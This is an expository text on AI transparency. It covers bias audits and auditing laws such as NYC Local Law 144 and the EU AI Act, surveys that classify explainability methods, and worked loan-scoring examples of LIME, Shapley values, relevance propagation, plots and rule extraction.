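Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction is also uncertain, since only the company can check it. The company replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the researchers note that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code, and that they couldn't examine COMPAS in the same way. They had also found defendants with long criminal histories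 and low scores, but without the formula they couldn't tell whether the low scores were correct or came from typing errors or miscalculations.

The audit therefore established, without an explanation of any score, that the errors fell unequally on the two groups, but it could not establish why. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* noted that because the calculations were secret, neither defendants nor the public could see what might be driving the disparity.

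### Laws that require audits

New York City was among the first places to require such audits. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions need an independent bias audit. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* adds that employers must tell applicants about the tool and let them request an alternative. The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach, so an employer whose tool scores 0.70 can comply by having the audit done and publishing a summary.

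In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city agency responsible had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The agency misses breaches partly because it learns about these tools mainly from employers. A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency struggled to spot breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post their audits. This made an employer that ignored the law completely harder to catch than one that complied badly.

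Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency also had more money and staff and was enforcing its rules more aggressively in general. These changes don't yet show that it is finding more breaches of the hiring law.

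The EU's AI Act relies more on records. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) lists credit scoring among the uses the Act classes as high-risk, so the Act's duties for such systems, which the EU is phasing in, would cover the lender's model. According to Verma and colleagues, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their training data, write technical documentation, and keep both the documents and the system's logs. Before selling a system in the EU, they must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. In some cases an independent organisation called a notified body carries out the assessment.

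The Act is less precise about what counts as good enough. For example, it requires "appropriate" accuracy, and Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, explains that a law covering so many uses can't easily set a threshold for each. He proposes that a system should normally be at least as accurate as the people who would otherwise do the job, or as a conventional technical system if that is more accurate. Under this proposal, the lender's network would have to predict repayment at least as well as its loan officers. This would give the auditor a usable standard for accuracy, but the lender could meet it and still approve Southside applicants at 0.70 of the Northside rate.

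The Act also covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers under the Act, as The Next Web reported that month. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026 that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first of its kind in any US state. These auditors will have a harder task than the lender's, because a general-purpose model has no single decision whose approval rate they can compare. Much will depend on which tests they choose and how much access they get.

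### What records leave out

Even complete records can't always show why a system reached a decision, and better enforcement won't change that. The High-Level Expert Group on AI acknowledged this limit of traceability in its 2018 draft, although it said traceability can reveal how a decision "came about". The lender's log might show that the network received an applicant's correct debt and payment history, that the lender had tested this version of the network, and that it returned a refusal. An auditor could confirm every entry and find that the lender had followed its procedures, but still be unable to tell the applicant which of the network's hundred features had led to the refusal.

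## How did the surveys of the 2010s sort explanation methods?

By 2018 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for finding out why a model produces a particular output. Their papers came from several fields and often used different words for the same thing, so other researchers wrote surveys to classify the methods. One of the most cited is Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, which appeared in September 2018, two months before AI4People named the principle of explicability.

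### From expert systems to explainable AI

In the mid-1970s, researchers began trying to build AI systems that could give reasons. In the expert systems of the 1980s, a program called an inference engine reached conclusions by chaining together rules supplied by specialists. The system could then explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. An expert system at the invented lender might have listed "the applicant has high debt" and "refuse anyone with high debt". But these systems were inflexible, and researchers turned to methods that predicted better but were harder to explain.

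The survey by Guidotti and colleagues includes several attempts from the 1990s to extract readable rules or a decision tree from a trained neural network. One of these, Trepan (1996), runs as many cases through the network as it needs and fits a decision tree to the outputs.

DARPA, the American military research agency, raised the profile of "explainable AI", or XAI, with a programme of 11 projects launched in 2017 and planned to run until 2021. A second group gathered around FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which attracted more than 500 people in February 2018. According to Adadi and Berrada, the researchers DARPA funded were mainly interested in complex pattern-recognition models for security, while the FAT* academics studied decisions with social and commercial effects. FICO, a company that sells credit-risk models, also ran a competition for models that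 were both accurate and explainable.

The number of papers on explainable AI grew quickly. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched Scopus in December 2019 and concluded that interest had spread through the research community only since 2017.

### How Adadi and Berrada chose their papers

Adadi and Berrada searched preprints and six databases (Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Google Scholar, CiteSeer and ScienceDirect). They combined the terms "intelligible", "interpretable", "transparency", "black box", "understandable", "comprehensible" and "explainable" with general terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", or with types of algorithm such as "deep learning" and "decision tree". They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers from 2004 to 2018, then followed references and citations to find more. They found 381 papers and mainly discuss those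 that other researchers cited often or that covered a topic well.

Three months later, the European expert group asked in its draft for systems that are "auditable, comprehensible and intelligible". "Comprehensible" and "intelligible" are among the survey's seven search terms, but "auditable" and "accountable" are not. The search would have found a paper about record-keeping or outside inspection only if that paper also used one of the seven terms or had a citation link to a paper that did. The survey is therefore a guide to the intelligibility half of explicability.

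### Four reasons to explain

Adadi and Berrada found four overlapping reasons for wanting explanations:

- **To justify.** People want reasons for a particular outcome, especially an unexpected one. Reasons also give an organisation an auditable way to defend its decisions as fair.
- **To control.** Understanding a system helps its developers find faults before they do harm. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients needed to go into hospital. Extensive testing revealed that it had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk.
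- **To improve.** Developers who know why a system produces an output have a better idea of how to change it.
- **To discover.** A model may have found something that people don't know. AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go much better than any human, and players would like to learn its strategies.

Only justification directly serves an applicant whom the lender has refused. The other three reasons mostly serve developers and scientists, who can use explanations that an applicant could not follow. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, similarly separate explanations oriented towards people and their values from explanations for checking models. They argue that mixing up these aims has slowed the field and that researchers have neglected model-checking.

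According to Adadi and Berrada, whether and how much a system needs explaining depends on how opaque it is and how serious its mistakes are. A system that selects advertisements needs little explanation because a bad choice hardly matters, while a system that diagnoses patients needs much more.

### The tree of methods

The survey has four axes: methods, measurement, human perception, and the choice between explaining and predicting. The first takes up most of the review and sorts the methods like this:

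- When the explanation becomes available
  - Interpretable by design: people can read the model itself, as with a short rule list or a points scorecard
  - Post-hoc: a separate procedure explains a finished model
- How much it explains
  - Global: the model's behaviour as a whole
  - Local: one output
- Which models it works on
  - Model-specific: one kind of model
  - Model-agnostic: any model
    - Visualisation
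      - Surrogate models: simple models that imitate the black box
      - Partial dependence plots: graphs of how the average output varies with a feature
      - Individual conditional expectation plots: the same graphs with a separate line for each case
    - Knowledge extraction
      - Rule extraction: if-then rules drawn from a trained network
      - Model distillation: a smaller model trained to reproduce a larger one's outputs
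    - Influence methods
      - Sensitivity analysis: how far the output moves when the inputs change
      - Layer-wise relevance propagation: a division of the output among the inputs, working backwards through a network's layers
      - Feature importance: how much each feature contributes
    - Example-based explanation
      - Prototypes and criticisms: typical cases, and cases that the typical ones represent badly
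      - Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that would have produced a different output

Every method can be classified on each of the three main branches. The lender's two-feature formula is interpretable by design and gives a global explanation. A letter explaining one refusal by the lender's neural network is post-hoc and local, and the procedure that produced it may be model-specific or model-agnostic.

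Global and local explanations are the ends of a scale, and others in between cover one part of a model or a group of predictions. The lender could explain its whole network, the part that handles debt, its refusals in Southside, or one refusal. Adadi and Berrada report that global explanations are hard to achieve in practice once a model has more than a few parameters.

A lender that insists on a model-specific explanation method, which works only on certain models, may have to give up a model that predicts better. A model-agnostic method leaves the lender free to choose its model, but such methods often rely on a surrogate or another approximation, which makes the explanation less accurate.

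Some methods are misclassified. Layer-wise relevance propagation and rule extraction that analyses a network unit by unit are both listed as model-agnostic, but neither works without access to the network's internals. An auditor who can only submit applications and see the decisions might choose either method from this list and then find that she can't use it. Surrogate models are also an odd fit for the visualisation category, because a surrogate can be a formula with nothing to draw.

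### Measurement, people and prediction

Adadi and Berrada found little work on whether explanations are any good, and they discuss only a handful of papers. They say explanations are hard to evaluate partly because one that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. They present three kinds of test. The most demanding has experts use the explanations in their real work, as when loan officers use them to review refusals. A less demanding test gives laypeople a simplified task, such as predicting the network's decision on an invented application. The least demanding involves no people, only a formal measure such as the number of rules, and it makes sense only if earlier tests have shown that the measure tracks understanding.

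The following year, Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, surveyed metrics alongside methods.

The third axis concerns the people who receive explanations. Few of the papers mention them, so Adadi and Berrada draw on a review of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, that they select one or two causes, and that they explain things in conversation, taking account of what the other person knows. A refused loan applicant would therefore want to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and a list of a hundred feature scores would answer that poorly.

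Adadi and Berrada call the fourth axis, explain or predict, the "antithesis" of explainable AI. They also report an objection from Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, who pointed out that people aren't very good at explaining their own decisions either and argued that observing a system's outputs over time is enough to judge its credibility. Adadi and Berrada accept that explanations are costly and not always necessary.

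Norvig's proposal amounts to a continuous audit of outputs. At the lender, it would reveal the network's error rate and the gap between Northside and Southside. But it could miss a flaw like the wolf classifier's reliance on snow until conditions changed. It also wouldn't tell a refused applicant why they were refused.

### Three other surveys

Adadi and Berrada thought Guidotti and colleagues' survey was too detailed for readers who wanted a quick overview, and criticised it for leaving out evaluation. Other researchers started from different questions. The table shows where each survey places LIME, a method from 2016. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one case, runs them through the black box and fits a simple model to the results.

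| Survey | Sorts methods by | Main classes | Where LIME goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* | Timing, scope and range of models, then technique | The tree above | Local explanation, and surrogate models under visualisation |
| Guidotti and colleagues | The problem to solve | Model explanation, outcome explanation, inspection, transparent design | Outcome explanation, by feature importance |
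| Gilpin and colleagues | What the method explains | Processing, representation, explanation-producing systems | Processing, as a proxy model |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The kind of model, with explainability defined by audience | Transparent models and post-hoc techniques, then techniques for each kind of model | Explanation by simplification, and local explanation |

Guidotti and colleagues define each problem by what the researcher starts with and what the researcher must produce. In their notation, *b* is the black box, *D* is a dataset and *c* is a model that people can understand.

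| Problem | Start with | Produce | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | *b* and *D* | A *c* that imitates *b* as a whole | Rules that reproduce the network's decisions |
| Outcome explanation | *b*, *D* and one case | A *c* that imitates *b* locally, and the reason for that outcome | A letter to one applicant |
| Inspection | *b* and *D* | A picture or text that shows how *b* behaves | A graph of approvals against debt |
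| Transparent design | *D* only | A *c* that replaces the black box | The two-feature formula |

They distinguish a model's accuracy, which is how closely *c* matches the truth, from its fidelity, which is how closely *c* matches *b*. If the lender's network wrongly refuses people who would have repaid, a faithful imitation must refuse them too.

Their main table also shows what researchers had been working on: of its 54 methods, 22 are for model explanation, 13 for inspection, 12 for transparent design and only 7 for outcome explanation. Five of those seven explain deep networks that process images or text. The lender could use the other two, LIME and a rule-based method called MES, to explain a single refusal based on a table of financial data. This count slightly understates the options, because Guidotti and colleagues place Integrated Gradients under inspection, although it can score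 the inputs behind a single output. Still, most of the listed methods would not help an individual applicant.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on deep networks and distinguishes explanations of a network's processing, explanations of its representation, and systems that produce explanations themselves. One network it describes has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify a single image. The paper compares explaining the processing to following a program as it runs, and explaining the representation to examining the data the program stores. At the lender, an explanation of the processing would address why an application led to a refusal, and an explanation of the representation would address whether the network has encoded the applicant's district. An explanation-producing system is designed to make its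 workings easier to understand, or trained to give reasons along with its answers.

Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations by two conflicting standards, interpretability and completeness. An interpretable explanation is simple enough for its reader to understand, while a more complete one lets the reader anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A list of every parameter and operation would be perfectly complete, but nobody could understand it. Gilpin and colleagues consider it "fundamentally unethical" to win trust with a simplified description if users can't understand its limitations. By that standard, the lender should tell applicants what its letters leave out.

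Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications. They divide transparent models into three levels:

- A person can work through a simulatable model in their head.
- Each input, parameter and calculation in a decomposable model makes sense on its own.
- Mathematical analysis can show how an algorithmically transparent model will behave.

"Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI" (2019) divides post-hoc techniques into six kinds, which explain a model in words, in pictures, locally (one part of its behaviour at a time), through examples, by simplification (building a simpler model), or by scoring how much each feature matters. It then reviews the techniques available for each kind of model.

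Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability in relation to an audience but arrange the methods by model and technique. The audience appears in a separate table of nine goals, which also lists the papers that pursue each one. More than 100 papers aim at "informativeness", meaning that they provide information about a model or its problem, while 14 aim at fairness, 9 at trustworthiness and 1 at privacy. These counts are only weak evidence against Biecek and Samek's view that researchers have neglected model-checking, because almost any explanation provides information and the counts don't show how many papers used it to find faults.

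### One explanation in several boxes

The lender's formula is a simple test of these classifications. A decision tree with one question reproduces all the formula's decisions: it refuses the loan if debt is high and grants it otherwise. The tree leaves out missed payments, which change the formula's score but never its decision.

In Adadi and Berrada's taxonomy, the lender's rule is both a surrogate model, under visualisation, and an extracted rule, under knowledge extraction. Guidotti and colleagues would call it model explanation, Gilpin and colleagues would place it under processing, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call it simplification. If the lender sends the rule to a refused applicant, it becomes a local explanation. It is also a counterfactual, because it shows that she would have got the loan if her debt had been low.

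In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy. Some papers sort methods by mechanism, such as altering the inputs or exploiting the model's structure. Others sort by result, such as a surrogate, a set of feature scores or an example. Others use independent dimensions, such as whether an explanation is local or global, and the rest combine all three approaches.

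Some of the disagreements he found are only about names. LIME is called a "surrogate model" in one paper and "explanation by simplification" in another, two terms for the same thing. A third paper classes it under feature importance, which is also correct because LIME builds a surrogate to show which features matter.

Other disagreements could mislead someone choosing a method. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both score the inputs of a neural network. McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT uses perturbation, which alters the inputs, and that Integrated Gradients uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Samek and Müller instead place Integrated Gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the network's structure. The label "perturbation" is understandable because both methods compare the case with a reference input. But both also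 need access to the network's internals, so an auditor with only black-box access can't run either one, even though she can alter the inputs.

Speith is most critical of the mixed taxonomies, including Barredo Arrieta and colleagues'. These taxonomies treat "local", "visual", "simplification" and "feature relevance" as alternatives, although "local" describes how much a method explains, "visual" describes the form of the explanation, and the other two describe what the explanation contains. LIME could plausibly go in all four categories. Some of these taxonomies also have no place for methods that give local or visual explanations but work on only one kind of model. Many methods do this, for example by drawing a heat map over the image that a network has classified.

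Speith didn't choose his eleven papers systematically, so we can't tell from them how common such conflicts are. But the conflicts he found are real, because he sets the papers' own classifications side by side. To resolve them, he treats mechanism, result, scope and output format as separate dimensions and lets a method take several values on some of them. He also proposes a searchable database of methods and a decision tree to help people choose a method.

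The best way to sort methods also depends on the reader. Speith suggests that people who develop methods will care most about mechanisms, while people who build applications will care about what their users receive. He cites Langer and colleagues' suggestion that local explanations matter more to people affected by a decision, while regulators are more concerned with discrimination in general. The lender would therefore want a local method when writing to an applicant and a global one when answering a regulator.

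By 2021 there were enough taxonomies for researchers to survey the surveys. Schwalbe's *XAI Method Properties* (2021) combined the most cited taxonomies and illustrated the result with more than 50 methods. It found that the taxonomies differed in focus but overlapped at many points. The work grew into Schwalbe and Finzel's *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), which is meant to help researchers and practitioners choose a method for a particular use.

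### What later surveys kept and added

Speith found only three distinctions that all eleven papers shared: interpretable by design or post-hoc, model-specific or model-agnostic, and local or global. Adadi and Berrada's tree includes all three. Later surveys have kept the tree's four groups of techniques less consistently, and have arranged the methods below the three distinctions in several other ways.

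*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reorganises Guidotti and colleagues' taxonomy by type of data, because someone with a table of loan applications can't use a method that highlights parts of a photograph. Vilone and Longo's *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (2021) sorts methods by whether they produce numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. Sokol and Flach, whose work Speith reviews, add a "model-class specific" level between model-specific and model-agnostic. Layer-wise relevance propagation would fit this level, since it works on many layered networks but not on every model.

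A review of 155 papers, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Importance, Use Domains, Stages, Output Shapes, and Challenges* (2025), still sorts methods by stage and by the form of their output. Researchers have made less progress in defining what explanations are for. Adadi and Berrada called for more formal work in 2018. But when Moshkovitz and colleagues classified recent papers, they found that few formally defined a goal.

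Foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, are harder to fit into the older schemes. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) describes the position of these models as ambiguous, because their complexity makes them very difficult to interpret, yet researchers increasingly use them to build explainable models. The surveys of 2018 mostly assumed that an explanation would be simpler than the model it explained, like a short rule or a small decision tree. If the lender used a large language model to turn its network's feature scores into letters to applicants, an applicant would depend on two black boxes, and an auditor would have to check both the scores and the letters.

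## How do the main families of explanation methods work?

The lender's two-feature formula is small enough that we can check an explanation method by hand. Suppose an analyst can see the formula's scores but not the formula, and wants to explain the score of an applicant with high debt and a missed payment. The applicant scored 20, and a loan requires 60. The calculations below weight the four combinations of debt and payment record equally, as if each were equally common among the lender's applicants.

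### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one. For the lender, an obvious choice is a straight-line formula, which takes off a fixed number of points for each problem and has no extra term for having both. The line with the smallest total squared error is:

Surrogate score = 85 − 40D − 20M

| High debt (D) | Missed payment (M) | Real score | Surrogate score |
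|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 85 |
| 0 | 1 | 70 | 65 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 45 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 25 |

The surrogate gets every decision right, but its scores are all off by 5 points. The real formula subtracts an extra 20 points when someone has both debt and a missed payment. A linear model can't represent that interaction, so the fit adds 10 points to the deduction for each.

This line describes all applicants at once. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a separate surrogate to each case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model *g* that minimises

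L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the black box and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features that *g* uses. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the case:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over altered copies *z* of the case, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. In practice LIME works like this:

1. Describe the case in terms a person can understand, such as which words a text contains.
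2. Make many copies with some of those items removed at random.
3. Run each copy through the black box and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Choose a few features, and fit a straight line to the weighted results.

For the applicant with both problems, suppose each change to her file divides a copy's weight by three. Her own file has weight 9, the two files with one problem have weight 3 each, and the clean file has weight 1. The best-fitting line is then 91.25 − 45D − 25M, which is off by only 1.25 points for her score but by 11.25 for the clean applicant's. If the weights fell off more steeply, the deductions would approach 50 for debt and 30 for the missed payment, which are the points she would gain by fixing each problem alone. LIME's explanation therefore depends on what counts as "near", which the analyst has to decide.

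The analyst also has to decide how simple the explanation should be. If the lender can mention only one factor in its letter, the best line under equal weights is 75 − 40D, which is off by up to 15 points.

LIME cannot explain some model behaviour, whatever its settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. LIME explains an image by greying out patches of it, and no patch is responsible for the tint. A straight line may also fit the model's behaviour badly even close to the case being explained, although the analyst can measure the error on the altered copies of that case and report it.

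LIME would show a refused loan applicant that her debt counted for more than her missed payment. A loan officer could check whether the main factors make sense, as a doctor might when LIME lists sneezing and headache as reasons for predicting flu. Developers probably gain the most. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of training examples, almost all in the atheism class, so the classifier would not have been as accurate on other texts.

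The two lines leave out the interaction, so an applicant would not learn from them that the two problems count against her more together than separately. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) raise a broader doubt about giving local surrogates to laypeople, because such models trade off accuracy, simplicity and the range of cases they cover, and nobody had yet worked out how to convey those limits to someone without training.

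### Plots of the model's behaviour

A partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how the average output changes with one feature. To plot debt, the analyst takes every applicant in the data, sets their debt to a chosen value *d*, leaves everything else alone, and averages the *N* scores:

PD(d) = (1/N) Σ f(d, other features of applicant i)

With low debt, the lender's scores are 80 and 70, which average 75. With high debt they are 50 and 20, which average 35. The plot is a line that falls from 75 to 35.

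No applicant follows that line. An applicant with a clean payment record would fall from 80 to 50, and one with a missed payment from 70 to 20. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots show a separate line for each applicant, so the analyst can see that the drop from debt is 30 points in one case and 50 in the other. The partial dependence plot is the average of these lines.

Averaging can hide a feature's effect when it runs in opposite directions for different cases. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box: Visualizing Statistical Learning with Plots of Individual Conditional Expectation*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 cases in which a feature raised the outcome in about half and lowered it equally steeply in the rest. They trained a model on these cases and plotted its predictions as the feature varied. The average line (the partial dependence plot) was nearly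 flat, as if the feature didn't matter, but the lines for individual cases formed a clear cross.

They also found a milder version in real data on Boston-area house prices. On average, the age of an area's homes barely changed the model's prediction. But colouring the lines by number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

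Two variations make such patterns easier to see. A centred plot starts every line at zero, so the lender's lines would fall to −30 and −50. A derivative plot shows the slope of each line. If a feature doesn't interact with any other, all the slopes match.

The partial dependence plot also depends on which applicants are in the data. If only one applicant in ten had missed a payment, the averages would be 79 and 47, and debt would appear to subtract 32 points instead of 40, even though the formula would be the same.

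A loan officer can use the average line to see the general trend, and a developer can use the individual lines to look for interactions. An applicant would need her own line, which climbs from 20 to 70 as debt goes from high to low. In principle an ICE plot contains it, but *VINE* (2019) points out that the lines overlap when there are many cases, and that earlier tools couldn't single one out. Both plots also handle only one or two features at a time, so with a hundred features, someone has to guess which ones to plot. The procedure may also create impossible applicants, such as someone with no loans and high debt.

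### Influence methods

Influence methods assign each feature a number for its effect on an output. Three of these methods each produce a different kind of number for the same applicant because they measure different things.

**Sensitivity analysis** measures how much the output would move if a feature changed slightly. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Understanding, Visualizing and Interpreting Deep Learning Models*, write the relevance of feature *i* as the size of the output's slope with respect to that feature:

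Rᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

If the lender's formula accepted values between 0 and 1, its slope would be −30 − 20M for debt and −10 − 20D for a missed payment. For the applicant with both problems, the sensitivities (the sizes of these slopes) are 50 and 30. They add up to 80, although she lost only 60 points. For an applicant with neither problem, the sensitivities are 30 and 10, although she lost no points.

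This makes sensitivity a poor explanation of why a model produced an output. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The classifier based its prediction on the rooster's red comb and wattle, but sensitivity analysis highlights the flowers because changing those pixels could reveal more of the rooster and raise the score.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** divides up the output itself. Working backwards through a neural network, a unit *k* with relevance Rₖ passes it to the units *j* that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

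Rⱼ = Σₖ [ xⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ xⱼwⱼₖ ] × Rₖ

Here xⱼ is the activation of unit *j*, and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to *k*. In practice the denominator includes a tiny term to avoid division by zero. Without that term, the method conserves relevance, meaning that the relevance in each layer adds up to the output.

The method needs a network, so suppose the lender built a small one with three middle units to calculate the points an applicant loses. The first unit outputs D and the second outputs M. The third outputs D + M − 1, or zero if that is negative, so it is active only when both problems are present. The network's output is 30 times the first unit, plus 10 times the second, plus 20 times the third.

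For the applicant with both problems, the output is 60. The backward pass gives 30 points to the first unit, 10 to the second and 20 to the third. The first unit passes its 30 points to debt, and the second passes its 10 to the missed payment. The third unit received equal contributions from both features, so it passes 10 points to each. Debt ends up with 40 points and the missed payment with 20, which still add up to 60.

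Those numbers depend on how the network does its arithmetic. The lender could replace the third unit's calculation with D + 3M − 3, and every applicant would get the same score. But the missed payment would then contribute three times as much as debt to that unit, so the final shares would become 35 and 25. The shares also depend on how the method treats constants such as the −1. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which proposed the method, defines it as a set of constraints and notes that different procedures can satisfy them with different results.

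Unlike sensitivity in the form above, relevance can also be negative. Samek and colleagues used both methods on a message that a network had correctly classified as medical. Relevance propagation marked "discomfort" as evidence for that topic and "astronaut" as evidence against it, while sensitivity analysis could show only that such words mattered.

**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to features in a method called SHAP. The analyst chooses a starting point, adds the applicant's real features one at a time, and records how much each changes the score. A feature's effect can depend on the order in which features are added, so its Shapley value is the average effect over all possible orders.

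Take the applicant with low debt and a clean record as the starting point, with a score of 80:

| Order | Change from debt | Change from missed payment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 80 to 50: −30 | 50 to 20: −30 | 20 |
| Missed payment first | 70 to 20: −50 | 80 to 70: −10 | 20 |
| Average | −40 | −20 | |

The averages account for all 60 points that the applicant lost. For *n* features, the general formula is:

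φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature *i*, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have their real values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee's case for this formula is that no other way of dividing the score among the features has three properties at once:

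- **Local accuracy:** the shares and the starting score add up to the real score.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent gets no share.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its share doesn't fall.

A thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), later reworked their definitions and formally proved two of their theorems. The second theorem is that the slopes of LIME's line are the Shapley values if LIME drops its complexity penalty and uses a particular set of weights. Those weights make the line pass through the starting score and the applicant's own score, which for the lender gives 80 − 40D − 20M. Here the slopes match those of the equally weighted surrogate, but the two can differ once three or more features interact.

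The properties don't determine the starting point. SHAP normally starts from the average prediction, here 55. Setting debt to high alone lowers the expected score to 35, and setting the missed payment alone lowers it to 45. Averaging over the two orders assigns −22.5 to debt and −12.5 to the missed payment. These values account for the 35-point gap between the applicant and the average, while the earlier values of −40 and −20 account for the gap between her and someone with a clean file. Both answers are correct, but a letter giving either one would be hard to interpret without its starting point.

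Correlated features cause a further problem. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the features in S. If people in Southside tend to have more debt, learning that an applicant lives there lowers her expected score, so her postcode is assigned part of the drop even if the formula never uses it. A common shortcut is to treat the features as independent, which avoids this problem but again tests the model on unrealistic applicants.

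The other practical problem is the amount of computation, since the exact calculation for *n* features needs up to 2ⁿ sets. Kernel SHAP reduces this by fitting the weighted line to a sample of the sets, and Deep SHAP by using the structure of a neural network to combine values calculated for its parts. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes SHAP as an industry standard that data scientists often fall back on when they don't know the alternatives.

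With any of these scores, a developer can spot a feature that shouldn't matter, and a loan officer can see which part of a file to check first. An applicant is more likely to be misled. Her missed payment has a Shapley value of −20, so she might expect clearing it to bring her closer to a loan. It would, but her score would only rise to 50, and the lender would still refuse her. If the analyst explains the decision instead of the score, the method attributes the refusal entirely to her debt, because the lender refuses everyone with high debt and nobody else. A list of scores also doesn't show which features interact, since each number includes a share of the interaction.

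### Rule extraction and distillation

Rule extraction turns a trained network into if-then rules. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on it and dated the first method to 1988. Earlier surveys mainly classified methods by how much of the network they examine, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues also classify them by technique.

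Pedagogical methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. At the lender, the analyst would submit all four input combinations, see two loans and two refusals, and look for the shortest rule that fits, which is to refuse if debt is high and lend otherwise. A real network has too many input combinations to list, so the method must choose which ones to try. Trepan, the tree-building method from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), chooses its own queries.

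Decompositional methods find the conditions that activate each unit in a network and join them into rules from input to output. In the lender's small network, the first unit is active when debt is high, and it takes off 30 points by itself. An applicant can lose at most 20 points and still get a loan, so high debt is enough for a refusal. The second unit takes off only 10, which is not enough. The third is active only when debt is high, so it never changes the decision. The method produces the same rule as before, but by tracing the calculation inside the network. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches by examining the units but extracting rules directly from input to output.

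Beyond accuracy and fidelity, El Mekkaoui and colleagues list measures such as completeness and consistency. Completeness is the share of cases that a rule covers. "Refuse if debt is high and there is a missed payment" is never wrong about the lender's decisions, but it covers only one of the four combinations of debt and payment history. Consistency is whether the rules stay the same when developers retrain the network. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers, and the computation can grow exponentially with network size. For deeper networks, *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) describes an algorithm by Zilke and colleagues that extracts rules for each layer and then merges them.

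**Distillation** trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) train the student on both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities, called soft targets. Soft targets carry more information than a label. In the lender's records, the applicants who scored 50 and 20 both appear as "refused", but the scores show that one came much closer to a loan.

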